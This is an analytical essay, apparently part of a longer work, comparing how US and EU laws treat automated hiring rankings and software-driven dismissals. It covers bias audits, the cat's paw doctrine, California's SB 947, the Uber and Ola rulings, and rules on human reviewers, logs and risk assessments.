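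An employer covered by the city's law must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before using it. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The law sets no passing mark, so an employer can publish results that show severe bias and keep using the tool, although the figures may help someone sue under discrimination law.

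The audit can also miss the gap that matters. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor calculates how many people in each group score above the median, and divides each group's rate by the highest one. Suppose that 156 of the 300 men in Case A and 94 of the 200 women score in the top half:

Audit ratio = (94 ÷ 200) ÷ (156 ÷ 300) = 0.47 ÷ 0.52 = 0.90

At the company's cut-off of 40, the ratio is 0.50. The audit would report 0.90 because it compares the groups at a point in the ranking that the recruiter never uses.

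Sharma and Molamohammadi cite an analysis of 116 filed audits that found widespread under-reporting, through missing demographic data, opaque methods and unsuitable measures. Some auditors reported the demographic makeup of the group that advanced, when they should have tested whether the tool filtered out qualified people from different groups at different rates. Platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed hold applicant data that an auditor may need but have no duty to share it.

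For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Critics of the law often quote the 5% figure that comes from those 18 reports, but the other 95% of employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some had no such software, and others may have concluded that a recruiter's role took them outside the definition. The researchers called the absence of a posting "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell a violation from a lawful decision not to publish.

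The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department's enforcement in December 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two about these tools in two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

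Employers had little to fear because rejected applicants rarely knew that a tool had scored them and so had no reason to complain. Higher fines alone would not have fixed this. A first violation costs little, but later ones cost up to $1,500 and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year of unlawful use could in theory already cost more than half a million dollars.

### Case A under each test

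To compare the laws, suppose that Case A happened in each place and that the company is large enough for California's rules to apply. The table adds two variations in which the recruiter opens all 500 applications with the scores visible. In one, the recruiter skims each application for 20 seconds, which takes less than three hours in total. In the other, the recruiter reads each for three minutes, which takes 25 hours.

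| Test | The 460 unopened applications | All 500 skimmed | All 500 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Automated | Automated if the recruiter draws strongly on the score | Human |
| United Kingdom | Automated | Unclear, and reliance on profiling counts against the employer | Human |
| California privacy rules | Covered | Covered unless the recruiter analyses the applications | Not covered |
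| Colorado | Covered | Presumed covered | Presumed covered, but the employer has a good chance of rebutting it |
| New York City | Covered | Covered if the score outweighs every other criterion | Probably not covered |

Under all five tests, the 460 unopened applications count as decided by the software. The person who chose to stop at 40 considered none of those applicants individually and knew only that the software had ranked them lower. The company could cite that choice as human involvement, but human involvement is a weak legal defence when the ranking kept applicants from being reviewed.

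The recruiter, however, opened and turned down 28 applications that the software had ranked near the top. Most of these tests would treat those rejections as human decisions because the recruiter went against the ranking.

The laws differ most in how they treat skimming. A twenty-second review isn't obviously a sham, since recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study spent about that long on each application when they had no software, though each application contained limited information. A court or regulator would need to know whether the recruiter ever reached a different result from the score, and why. In such doubtful cases, Colorado presumes against the employer until the employer produces evidence.

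### The incentive to add a person

Under California's privacy rules, an employer that involves a capable person enough in a decision doesn't have to provide the notices, explanations and appeals the rules otherwise require. The best argument for this design is that it gives employers a reason to do what regulators want. A company whose recruiters already read every application carefully doesn't have to build a compliance system it doesn't need, and applicants get the review before the decision, when it can still change who is hired.

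An employer can get the same benefit by only claiming that people review the applications. If a recruiter earns $40 an hour, reading the other 460 applications in Case A costs $920, while writing a policy that says recruiters consider every applicant costs almost nothing. An applicant who receives no notice is unlikely to challenge the policy. The recruiters may sincerely believe it, since many of those interviewed by Surati and colleagues described themselves as the ones who decide. New York City's experience suggests that many employers will decide that a law doesn't apply to them if nobody checks.

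Colorado's duties apply even when a human makes the decision, so an employer cannot avoid them simply by adding a person. A rejected applicant still learns that software played a part and can ask for a review, even if the company insists that its recruiter made the choice. This suits rankings because a ranking can largely determine the outcome before any person becomes involved.

Crenshaw argues that the presumption weakens the incentive to review carefully, since an employer that reviews carefully may face the same duties as one that doesn't. This objection would have been serious under the broader of the two standards, but it is weaker now that the state has chosen the narrower one, because employers can rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review. Careful employers still have to document what their reviewers did, and some may decide that sending every rejected applicant a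 notice is cheaper. That would be tolerable, since the applicants would at least know about the software.

Enforcement is a more practical weakness. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties, and Crenshaw reports that the office plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. A vague notice or a hasty review may go unpunished for some time. But applicants who receive a notice will have something specific to complain about, unlike New Yorkers under Local Law 144.

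### Reviewing thousands of applicants

Employers object, with reason, that they cannot carefully review every applicant for popular jobs. At three minutes each, 10,000 applications would take 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of one recruiter's full-time work. If a law required such review, employers would probably respond with quick approvals that technically met its definition.

European regulators have accepted part of this point. Their guidelines on Article 22 give the example of a business that receives tens of thousands of applications and can't practically find suitable candidates without first sifting the applications automatically. The sift may then be necessary for entering into a contract, which is one of the three permitted grounds. The company in Case A would struggle to use this argument because it has only 23 hours of reading left. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed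 rewording Article 22 so that the contract ground could apply even if a person could have made the decision. That would help the company considerably, although applicants would keep the right to human intervention.

Employers in the UK and Colorado avoid most of this work because the law requires a review only when someone asks. If 5% of the 10,000 applicants asked, the reviews would take 25 hours. A low number of requests, however, may mean that the notices were hard to understand.

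An employer can also reduce the number of applications it has to read by using a requirement that a person chose and can defend. If a hospital needs a licensed nurse, it can exclude applicants without a licence and read the rest. According to Crenshaw, Colorado's October draft accepted consistently applied hard cut-offs as evidence against material influence. If 9,000 of 10,000 applicants had no licence, reading the remaining 1,000 would take 50 hours. The hospital would still have to check that the parser hadn't missed anyone's licence, and discrimination law would still apply to the requirement. Reading only the top 40 is a different kind of cut-off because the software's ranking determines who meets it.

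## Whether performance reports call for different rules from candidate rankings

A manager deciding whether to dismiss one employee doesn't have to get through 10,000 applications, as a recruiter might. A law California passed in 2026 limits how far employers can rely on software to discipline or dismiss people, but sets no such limit for hiring. Whether lawmakers should write separate rules for hiring and dismissal depends on how different the decisions are.

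### How a dismissal differs from a rejection

Suppose the line manager in Case B supervises 40 pickers and the software flags two of them each week. Talking to each for half an hour takes the manager one hour a week. The recruiter in Case A would need 25 hours to spend three minutes on each application. A duty to hear everyone would therefore take far more of the recruiter's time than the manager's.

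The manager also tends to know things about the worker that the software doesn't capture. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, describes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for a health care company. Software scores her empathy, and she has struggled with the scoring because her voice is hoarse. Anyone who has worked with her could see what is wrong with the score. A recruiter has never met the applicants and, as Montgomery points out, sees only the system's finished recommendation, not the reasoning behind it. But a manager who knows a worker may also hold a grudge, which a recruiter is unlikely to hold against a stranger.

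Workers can also answer a report about themselves more easily than applicants can answer a ranking, as the lorries in Case B show. Dismissal also usually costs a person more than rejection does. Suppose the jobs in both cases are worth $20,000 more to someone than their next best option. The dismissed worker loses the full $20,000. With three jobs for 500 people, the average applicant had a 0.6% chance of being hired, so losing that chance costs $120.

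### Applicants who never learn why

The comparison changes if the same mistake follows an applicant from job to job. An average applicant with a 0.6% chance at each of 100 similar jobs has a good chance of getting at least one of them:

1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰ = 0.45

If a parser's error removes a candidate from all 100 searches, she loses a 45% chance of a job, worth about $9,000. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that Derek Mobley's rejections through Workday's platform often came before anyone at the employer had opened his file.

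These applicants have no manager to argue with and often no reason to suspect a mistake. A dismissed worker at least knows about the dismissal and roughly who decided it. That an applicant loses little in any one search is therefore a weak reason to give applicants less protection.

The differences justify different procedures. A conversation before dismissal can bring out a fact the software missed, while applicants would gain more from a notice, access to what the parser extracted, and regular tests of the ranking. Employers can include the notice in an automatic reply at very little cost.

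### The cat's paw doctrine

American courts have long dealt with decisions based on someone else's unreliable report. When a biased employee gets an unbiased superior to punish someone, courts call the superior a "cat's paw," a phrase Judge Richard Posner brought into employment law in 1990. It comes from a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts from a fire. The cat burns its paws, and the monkey takes the chestnuts.

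The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an Army reservist. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, resented his absences for training and asked a co-worker to help her "get rid of him". In January 2004 she gave him a warning for breaking a rule that he said did not exist. Under the warning, he had to report to her or her supervisor, Michael Korenchuk, whenever he had no patients.

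In April, Korenchuk told Linda Buck, the head of human resources, that Staub had left his desk without informing a supervisor. Staub said he had left a voicemail. Buck read Staub's personnel file and fired him. Staub then complained that Mulally had made up the accusation behind the warning, but Buck never asked Mulally about this. Nobody claimed that Buck herself was hostile to reservists.

A jury awarded Staub $57,640. The appeals court overturned the verdict because Buck had not relied only on the supervisors' word. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, holding that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of unlawful hostility, intends the act to lead to a dismissal or similar harm, and the act is a proximate (reasonably direct) cause of that harm. The supervisors' acts could still be a proximate cause even though Buck exercised her own judgement, because an injury can have several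 proximate causes.

The hospital argued that an independent investigation should protect an employer, but the Court refused to make that a fixed rule. The employer isn't liable if the investigation leads to a dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased report. But if the investigator relies on facts the biased supervisor supplied, the employer has in effect delegated the fact-finding to that supervisor. For example, the file Buck read for her own check contained Mulally's warning.

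Justice Samuel Alito agreed that Staub should win but would have protected an employer that knew of the possible bias, investigated reasonably and found too little evidence of it. He compared the decision-maker to a judge, who can believe a witness and still make the decision himself. The majority answered that a supervisor, unlike a witness, has authority from the employer.

*Staub* interpreted a law protecting members of the armed forces, but the Court called that law very similar to Title VII. The Ohio Employer Law Blog (2011) predicted that the doctrine would extend to Title VII and probably to disability claims, but not to age claims, which need proof that age made the difference. In *Sims v. MVM* (2013), a federal appeals court allowed the doctrine in age cases, but only if the supervisor's bias decided the outcome.

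### Whether software can take the supervisor's place

Case B looks a lot like *Staub*. A manager with no apparent prejudice dismisses someone because of a misleading report, and the personnel department checks the paperwork but not the facts. But the doctrine would apply only if the report met each part of the Court's test.

A supervisor is the employer's agent, but the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. This doesn't help the employer much, because a company can hardly deny responsibility for an instrument it uses. A vendor can be an agent, as Judge Lin's ruling on Workday recognised, so the requirement of an agent is not the main obstacle.

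The motive requirement is a much bigger obstacle, because the program in Case B has no motive. A plaintiff could look for one in the people behind it, such as supervisors whose prejudiced ratings an engineer used to train a scoring model. But those supervisors gave their ratings years earlier and had no plan to get this worker dismissed. In *Staub*, the Supreme Court also declined to combine one employee's hostility with another's innocent decision when the hostile employee did not intend the result.

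The intent requirement causes similar trouble. The Court said that it is not enough for a harm to be foreseeable. A person intends a result if they want it or believe it is substantially certain to follow. The operations manager who set the threshold at 90 items an hour may have been certain that somebody would lose a job, but did not choose the number because of anyone's race or military service.

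Only causation fits easily. The report of 80 items an hour led directly to the dismissal. A personnel officer who checks the report against the same records the software used repeats the software's mistake. Buck did much the same when she checked Korenchuk's accusation against a file containing Mulally's accusation.

A few changes to Case B show where the doctrine could still reach:

| What happened | Likely position under US federal law |
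|---|---|
| A supervisor sends the worker to the lorries because they need unloading | No cat's paw claim, since nobody had an unlawful motive |
| A supervisor who resents the worker's military service sends him there, hoping the low score will cost him his job | A strong cat's paw claim, even though software wrote the report |
| The eight missing hours were protected medical leave | A possible claim under the leave statute, whose rules bar employers from counting such leave against a worker |
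| The program subtracts points from every woman | Intentional discrimination by the employer, without any need for the doctrine |

The last row rests on *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991). A battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, and the Supreme Court held that openly treating women differently is intentional discrimination even if the policy is well meant. Few vendors would write such a rule, and a program that learns to use a neutral-looking proxy for sex is a harder case.

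*Vasquez v. Empress Ambulance Service* (2016) is closer to a case about an unreliable record. An ambulance worker complained that a colleague had sent her a sexual photograph. The colleague gave the company altered messages that seemed to show she had welcomed it. The company fired her and refused to look at her phone. A federal appeals court let her sue, holding that an employer can be liable if its own negligence gives effect to a co-worker's desire for revenge. *Staub* had left that question open. This standard would suit Case B well, since the manager was negligent in much the same way. But the colleague in *Vasquez* had a motive, so the ruling does not cover a record that is wrong by accident.

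Legal scholars had noticed the difficulty before employers used generative AI. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that most discrimination by data mining would be unintentional, so rules against intentional discrimination would rarely cover it. In *Antidiscriminatory Algorithms* (2018), Stephanie Bornstein took a broader view of intent, under which an employer that acts on an algorithm shaped by stereotypes may itself be discriminating intentionally. American courts do not yet seem to have applied *Staub* to a report that software produced without a biased person behind it, and they will probably refuse to do so if they follow its reasoning closely.

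The doctrine therefore does not help the worker in the original Case B. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone over an innocent arithmetical mistake. The worker needs a rule about how the employer uses the report.

### California's SB 947

California adopted such a rule when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, named it the No Robo Bosses Act, and the California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) said it would be the first law of its kind in the country.

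The final text of *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) forbids employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. An employer cannot use output that it can't corroborate or that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

When the employer announces the decision, it must also give the employee a written notice. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name a human contact and explain that the employee can ask for a description of their own data.

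The bill became weaker on its way to the governor. It was already a narrower successor to the California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025), which Newsom vetoed in October 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for a hearing in June, describes an intermediate version:

| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
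| Who is protected | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Notice to job applicants | Yes | No | No |
| Notice to workers before use | Yes | No | No |
| What the reviewer must do | Review the output and any other relevant information | Conduct an independent investigation | Corroborate the decision, possibly with the system's own data |
| Data the worker can request | Copy of 12 months' data | Copy of 12 months' data | Description of the data |

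The June version would also have barred employers from basing employment decisions on predictions of a worker's behaviour, beliefs or intentions. The final law forbids far fewer uses, such as inferring an employee's race or predicting and punishing the exercise of legal rights.

The change from investigation to corroboration matters most in Case B. The reviewer may use the data that "was collected or used to produce" the output, which here is 3,200 items and 40 hours. A reviewer could divide one by the other, get 80 again, confirm the score and honestly sign the notice. An independent investigator would probably have asked the worker or the supervisor, either of whom could have explained the missing eight hours.

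CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written for employers, says a manager will need to look at evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. The statute lists these only as examples of what a reviewer may use. Employers may still adopt the firm's stricter reading, which would make a better company policy, though following the words of the law could save time.

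The law doesn't require the reviewer to have any training, a minimum amount of time or independence from the manager who wants the dismissal. The named contact only has to provide more information and may have no power to change anything. But the description of the data could help the worker in Case B. If it shows the software counted 40 hours of picking, the worker will spot the mistake at once, but will already have lost the job.

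### Enforcement and the meaning of "primarily"

The law does not define "primarily". The manager in Case B read one report and dismissed the worker, which would surely qualify. A manager who also glanced at last year's appraisal could say the report was one of several reasons. The employer would then not have to corroborate the report or notify the employee, so the employee might never learn there was anything to contest.

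The law addresses part of this problem by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that a system was used, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. However, the clause is carelessly drafted. It refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", and "deactivation" appears to be left over from the versions that covered contractors. An employer could argue that the burden does not shift when it dismisses someone. The argument looks weak because the same sentence also includes termination, but a court may have to address it.

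California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law through damages and a civil penalty of $500 per violation. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), a record of the bill's successive summaries, shows that an early version would also have let workers sue for damages. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), the bill also lost an appeals process. California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue for some penalties under the state's labour code, may still give workers a way to sue, though SB 947 doesn't mention it.

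### What unions and businesses said

The unions argued for the bill partly on grounds of dignity. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's labour federation, told reporters that nobody should be "fired or disciplined by a robot, by an algorithm, without human oversight". She added that the bill should have been stronger. Supporters also cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, in which 60% of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it make final decisions without human input. ResumeBuilder sells résumé services, so it is not an ideal source for these figures, but even a much lower share would affect many workers.

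Newsom accepted part of this case when he vetoed SB 7. In his veto message, he agreed that unregulated use of these systems could harm workers. But he objected that the bill required notices even for "the most innocuous tools", and that its limits on customer ratings would take away a way of rewarding good employees. SB 947 dropped both provisions. Unions had meanwhile told him that his decisions on AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. According to Johnson, he signed seven of the nine they had asked him to sign.

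Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce said that the June version of the bill covered low-risk uses and employers of every size, and that any misstep would lead to expensive litigation. They also feared that the bill would discourage the use of tools that can reduce bias. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the Chamber still opposed the final bill, citing compliance costs and penalties.

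The complaint about cost is more persuasive against SB 7, which required a notice for every system that might affect a worker, than against the law Newsom signed. If a manager earning $50 an hour spends half an hour on each of 200 disciplinary cases a year, the checking costs $5,000. Many employers would do that much checking anyway before dismissing someone. The concern about bias is harder to answer, because a manager who distrusts an accurate score may replace it with their own prejudice. The law does not require any test of whether the reviewer's judgement is better than the score.

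The narrower law also leaves gaps that have little to do with cost. The Assembly committee describes delivery drivers who lost their bonuses because a company's cameras penalised them when other cars cut in front of them. The duty to corroborate may not apply in such cases, because withholding a bonus may not count as discipline. Nor does the duty cover promotions, even when a manager bases the decision entirely on a productivity score.

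### The Uber and Ola rulings

SB 947 does not protect ride-hailing drivers, who were among the first people to lose work because of software. A 2020 California ballot measure lets companies treat most of them as contractors, and the bill stopped covering contractors before it passed. Uber and Lyft had registered opposition to the bill.

European drivers have done better in court. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided several cases against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that a person had made each decision, because specialists in its Kraków office had reviewed the software's findings.

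In 2021 a lower court accepted that people had meaningfully reviewed Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts, but the appeal court disagreed. Uber had not shown what the reviewers were qualified to judge or how much they had contributed, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The appeal court concluded that human involvement had been little more than symbolic. The decisions therefore counted as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, and Uber had to explain them.

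In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain how it used fraud scores and earnings profiles. Both companies had argued that disclosure could reveal trade secrets or help people cheat. The court accepted that they might withhold some details, but required them to tell drivers enough to understand the decisions.

The rulings depended heavily on how little Uber could prove, so they don't mean that every remote review is symbolic. A company with good records of what its reviewers read and why they decided as they did might have won. The missing conversation would also count against the manager in Case B, but SB 947 would allow that omission as long as someone corroborated the score.

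The drivers won, but they did not get their answers immediately. Later in 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay about €584,000 in penalties because it had not fully complied with the order in two drivers' cases. A company can also explain an old decision without restoring the driver's account, which may be what the driver wants most.

### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024) has since set rules for companies that organise work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Its rules on these systems protect contractors as well as employees. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm.

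Employment decisions can have safeguards besides the human who signs them. A platform must have enough staff to oversee its systems, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. At least every two years, it must evaluate how the systems affect individual workers, with the workers' representatives taking part. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must change the system or stop using it.

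The directive also protects the overseers from dismissal, discipline and other bad treatment for doing their job. They need this protection because a reviewer who keeps rejecting the software's advice may look obstructive to the managers who bought it. SB 947 bans retaliation against employees who use their rights under the law or help to enforce it. A reviewer who refuses to corroborate a score might claim that protection, but the law doesn't name reviewers.

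Suppose the worker in Case B were a courier whose app counted eight hours of waiting at a broken-down warehouse as delivery time. The platform would have to give the courier written reasons no later than the day it closed the account, and provide a person to discuss them with. The courier could then ask for a review and expect a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision had infringed the courier's rights, the platform would have to correct it or, if that was impossible, pay compensation.

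These rules come much closer than California's to what the worker needs, because they allow the facts about the lorries or the warehouse to be considered in the decision. Their main weakness is that they apply only to platforms. An ordinary warehouse is not a platform, even if its software closely resembles a delivery app's, so the worker in Case B would have to rely on the GDPR and national dismissal law. The European Parliament has requested a directive on algorithmic management that would extend the requirement for human decisions on dismissal to other workplaces, but the request has no legal force.

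Even on a platform, the duty to have a human decide sets no standard for how carefully that person must think, so having human reviewers, as in Kraków, doesn't ensure careful review. To stop a platform from hiring people simply to approve closures, courts will have to read the duty together with the rules on training and authority.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Many had not done so at the start of the year, and in the first days after the deadline it was too early to count reliably how many had missed it. The European Commission usually takes some weeks to begin proceedings against late governments. The delay matters to workers because a directive alone imposes no duties on private companies. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier can ask a court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and can still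 use the GDPR as the drivers in Amsterdam did.

### When a performance report becomes a ranking

Software for managing employees often ranks them as well. The Assembly committee's examples include Centrical, which turns data on tasks, accuracy and sales into rankings of workers, and WorkTime, which scores office staff on productivity and distraction and can display the results on a leaderboard. An employer could use such a list to warn one person or to choose hundreds for redundancy, as the plaintiffs suing Meta say the company did.

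Suppose a company with 5,000 employees lays off the 500 with the lowest scores. Half an hour with each would take 250 hours, and the executives choosing the cut-off have probably never met most of them. The company is now much closer to Case A, although each person still stands to lose a job they already have. SB 947 does not define "termination", so a court might have to decide whether it covers these layoffs. If it does, a reviewer who checked each score separately could still miss a pattern:

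| | Employees | Laid off | Layoff rate | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3,000 | 200 | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Women | 2,000 | 300 | 15.0% | 85.0% |

The company keeps 85% of women and 93.3% of men, so women are more than twice as likely to lose their jobs. The ratio of those rates is 0.91, which passes the four-fifths rule. The difference is more than nine standard deviations, far beyond what chance could explain, but a company that checked only the four-fifths rule would miss it. Such a company should test the list as it would test a ranking of applicants, and still give each person on it the chance to say what the score left out.

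## How the people involved can be identified

A worker who wants to explain what a score left out has to reach someone who can change the result. A court or regulator needs to identify more people, because those who chose the software and its settings may matter more than the manager who signed the decision letter. An employer should also decide each person's role, since a reviewer's name is of little use if nobody knows what the reviewer was supposed to check.

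### Nine roles for a human in the loop

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine reasons why lawmakers might want a person to take part in an automated decision. The examples from Cases A and B are added here:

| Role | What the person is there for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catching errors, allowing for circumstances or countering bias | Noticing that the worker was unloading lorries |
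| Resilience | Taking over or stopping the system when it fails | Suspending the ranking when the parser returns blanks |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons | Explaining the dismissal |
| Dignitary | Treating the affected person with respect | Hearing the worker out first |
| Accountability | Taking legal or moral responsibility | Signing the dismissal |
| Stand-in | Showing that someone has done something about the risks | Letting the company say a person reviews every flag |
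| Friction | Slowing the system down | Waiting a day before rejecting 460 people |
| Warm body | Keeping a human in a job | Employing a recruiter |
| Interface | Helping people deal with the software | Telling an applicant what a score means |

These roles call for different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who only explains decisions needs to understand the software but doesn't need the power to overrule it. Someone who is there only to take the blame, whom Crootof and colleagues call a "liability sponge", needs neither that understanding nor that power.

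Employers often give one reviewer conflicting roles. The manager in Case B is supposed to both doubt the score and defend it to the worker, and someone who expects to defend a score has a reason not to look for faults in it. A recruiter whose job is partly to slow down rejections will look inefficient if the company counts how many vacancies each recruiter fills. One role can also be used to hide another. Crootof and colleagues point out that professionals who want to keep their jobs may argue that they are needed to catch errors, which draws attention away from improving the software.

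Even a reviewer who is clearly meant to correct mistakes may not correct many. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no person was involved, and 44% when someone was. The reviewers may well have caught many mistakes, though the two sets of cases could have differed in other ways. Still, a reviewer's name on an accusation was poor evidence that it was true.

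Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state what role they intend human reviewers to play, or to require companies to state it. A company that describes its reviewers' role convincingly could get lighter oversight, and one that refuses could face a fine or a presumption of bad faith. An employer can also split the roles among several people. In Case B, the line manager could check the facts, a personnel officer could hear an appeal, and the operations manager could answer for the threshold.

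How a person takes part also affects what a record can show. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can work out, to distinguish three arrangements. In the first, the person only watches while the software produces the answer. In the second, the software reduces a case to one question and treats the person's answer as the decision, roughly as when a manager accepts or rejects a flag. In the third, the software and the person go back and forth many times, as Jobindex's recruiters do when they leave the recommended list and search for themselves. A signature records the manager's single answer fairly well but shows almost nothing about an hour of searching. To document the search, the employer would need a record of the recruiter's searches and the CVs they opened.

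The same paper argues that the law should recognise these differences and avoid scapegoating people who couldn't have prevented a failure. It also finds a trade-off between attributing responsibility and explaining the system. This is plausible because the more a decision depends on a person's judgement, the less anyone can learn about it by inspecting the software.

### Assigning the overseer in advance

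The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires employers to choose a human overseer for high-risk AI before anything goes wrong. Most AI used in employment falls into this category, including systems that place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The category also covers AI used to decide on promotion, dismissal or working terms, to assign tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance.

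The ranking in Case A fits easily. Case B is less certain because the Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs. A program that only divides items by hours and compares the result with 90 may not do that. If the vendor's program had learned a normal pace from past data, the warehouse would find it harder to argue that the program isn't AI.

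Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the vendor to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard a result and stop the system. Under Article 26(2), the employer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives about the system before using it at work, and tell applicants that it is being used on them. The Act doesn't require employers to tell anyone who oversees the system.

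The overseer also doesn't have to be the person who decides. The company in Case A could assign oversight to an analyst who watches for malfunctions, while the recruiter still reads the top 40. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of the software's role and the main elements of certain decisions, but not for the name of the person who made them.

The difficulty arises partly because the Act combines several of the nine roles. Crootof and colleagues noted that the draft's oversight rule was meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which suggested a mix of correcting errors and protecting dignity. The final Act kept those aims. An analyst watching for malfunctions might do quite well at correcting errors but do nothing to protect the dignity of an applicant who never hears from anyone.

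None of these oversight duties applies to employers yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk requirements for employment systems to 2 December 2027, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market when the requirements start, until someone significantly changes their design. A vendor that sells a ranking tool before the requirements start could therefore keep its customers outside these rules for some time.

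### Telling people what the reviewer does

From January 2027, California's privacy rules require a business to explain to people such as job applicants how it will use the output of decision-making software before it uses the software on them. In the text published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026), this explanation may include the role of a person whose part in the decision falls short of the rules' standard for human involvement. The National Law Review gives the example of a reviewer who lacks the authority to overrule the software. It treats describing the person's role as compulsory, but the rules list it only as an example of what a business might explain.

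These rules do not apply to software that has a capable reviewer, so people can learn only about reviewers who do too little. Even then, they learn the reviewer's role but not the name. For example, the warehouse in Case B might write that a line manager reads a weekly report and decides whether to dismiss.

After a decision, people can ask how the business used the output, and the answer may again describe the reviewer's role. They have to know that they can ask, because the California Privacy Protection Agency dropped a proposal that would have required a notice after an adverse decision. A business that has used the software on someone more than four times in a year is also allowed to summarise the outputs. For the worker in Case B, 51 weeks at 100 items an hour and one week at 80 average 99.6. The warehouse would still have to explain how it used the output to decide on the dismissal,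 but the summary might not show the low week that mattered to that decision.

### Signing the risk assessment

The same California rules require a business to assess the risks to privacy before it uses software for significant decisions. Its report must identify the people who supplied information for the assessment, and give the names and positions of those who reviewed or approved it. The approvers must include someone with the authority to take part in deciding whether to use the software. The report can leave out lawyers who gave legal advice.

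Some software that evaluates employees by systematically observing them also needs an assessment, even if a capable person makes the final decision. The warehouse might therefore have to name its approvers even if its managers investigated every flag.

The approver is usually better to question about the system than the manager who read one report. But the approver may not have chosen the system's settings, and an executive may have signed the assessment long before the operations manager set the threshold at 90. The business must update the assessment within 45 days of a change that makes harm more likely or more serious. Raising the threshold to 95 would flag more workers and might count as such a change, though a company could easily treat it as routine.

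These names mostly stay inside the company. By 1 April 2028, a member of the executive team must tell the agency how many assessments the business carried out in 2026 and 2027, and attest under penalty of perjury that the information is correct. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full reports and get them within 30 days, but workers and applicants have no such right. The agency originally proposed that businesses send it a shortened version of every assessment, which would have made it easier for the agency to notice a poor one without waiting for a complaint.

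The business must keep each assessment for five years after completing it, or for as long as it continues to use the software that way, whichever is longer. Someone investigating a dismissal four years later could therefore find out who approved the software, but perhaps not who looked at the worker's score.

### Logs without names

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to automatically log events that help people spot risks and monitor how the system is working, but only its third paragraph mentions the people involved. That paragraph, which the European Commission's *Article 12* sets out in full, requires logs to identify the people who verified a result. It applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For those systems, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

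This requirement does not apply to employment software, although readers can easily miss this limit. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, wrongly lists the identity of human overseers among the minimum contents of every high-risk system's logs. An employer that followed this advice would keep better records than the law requires.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require vendors and employers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. That is long enough for a worker who complains the week after a dismissal, but much less helpful to the women in Case A, whose statistical evidence becomes convincing only after several searches.

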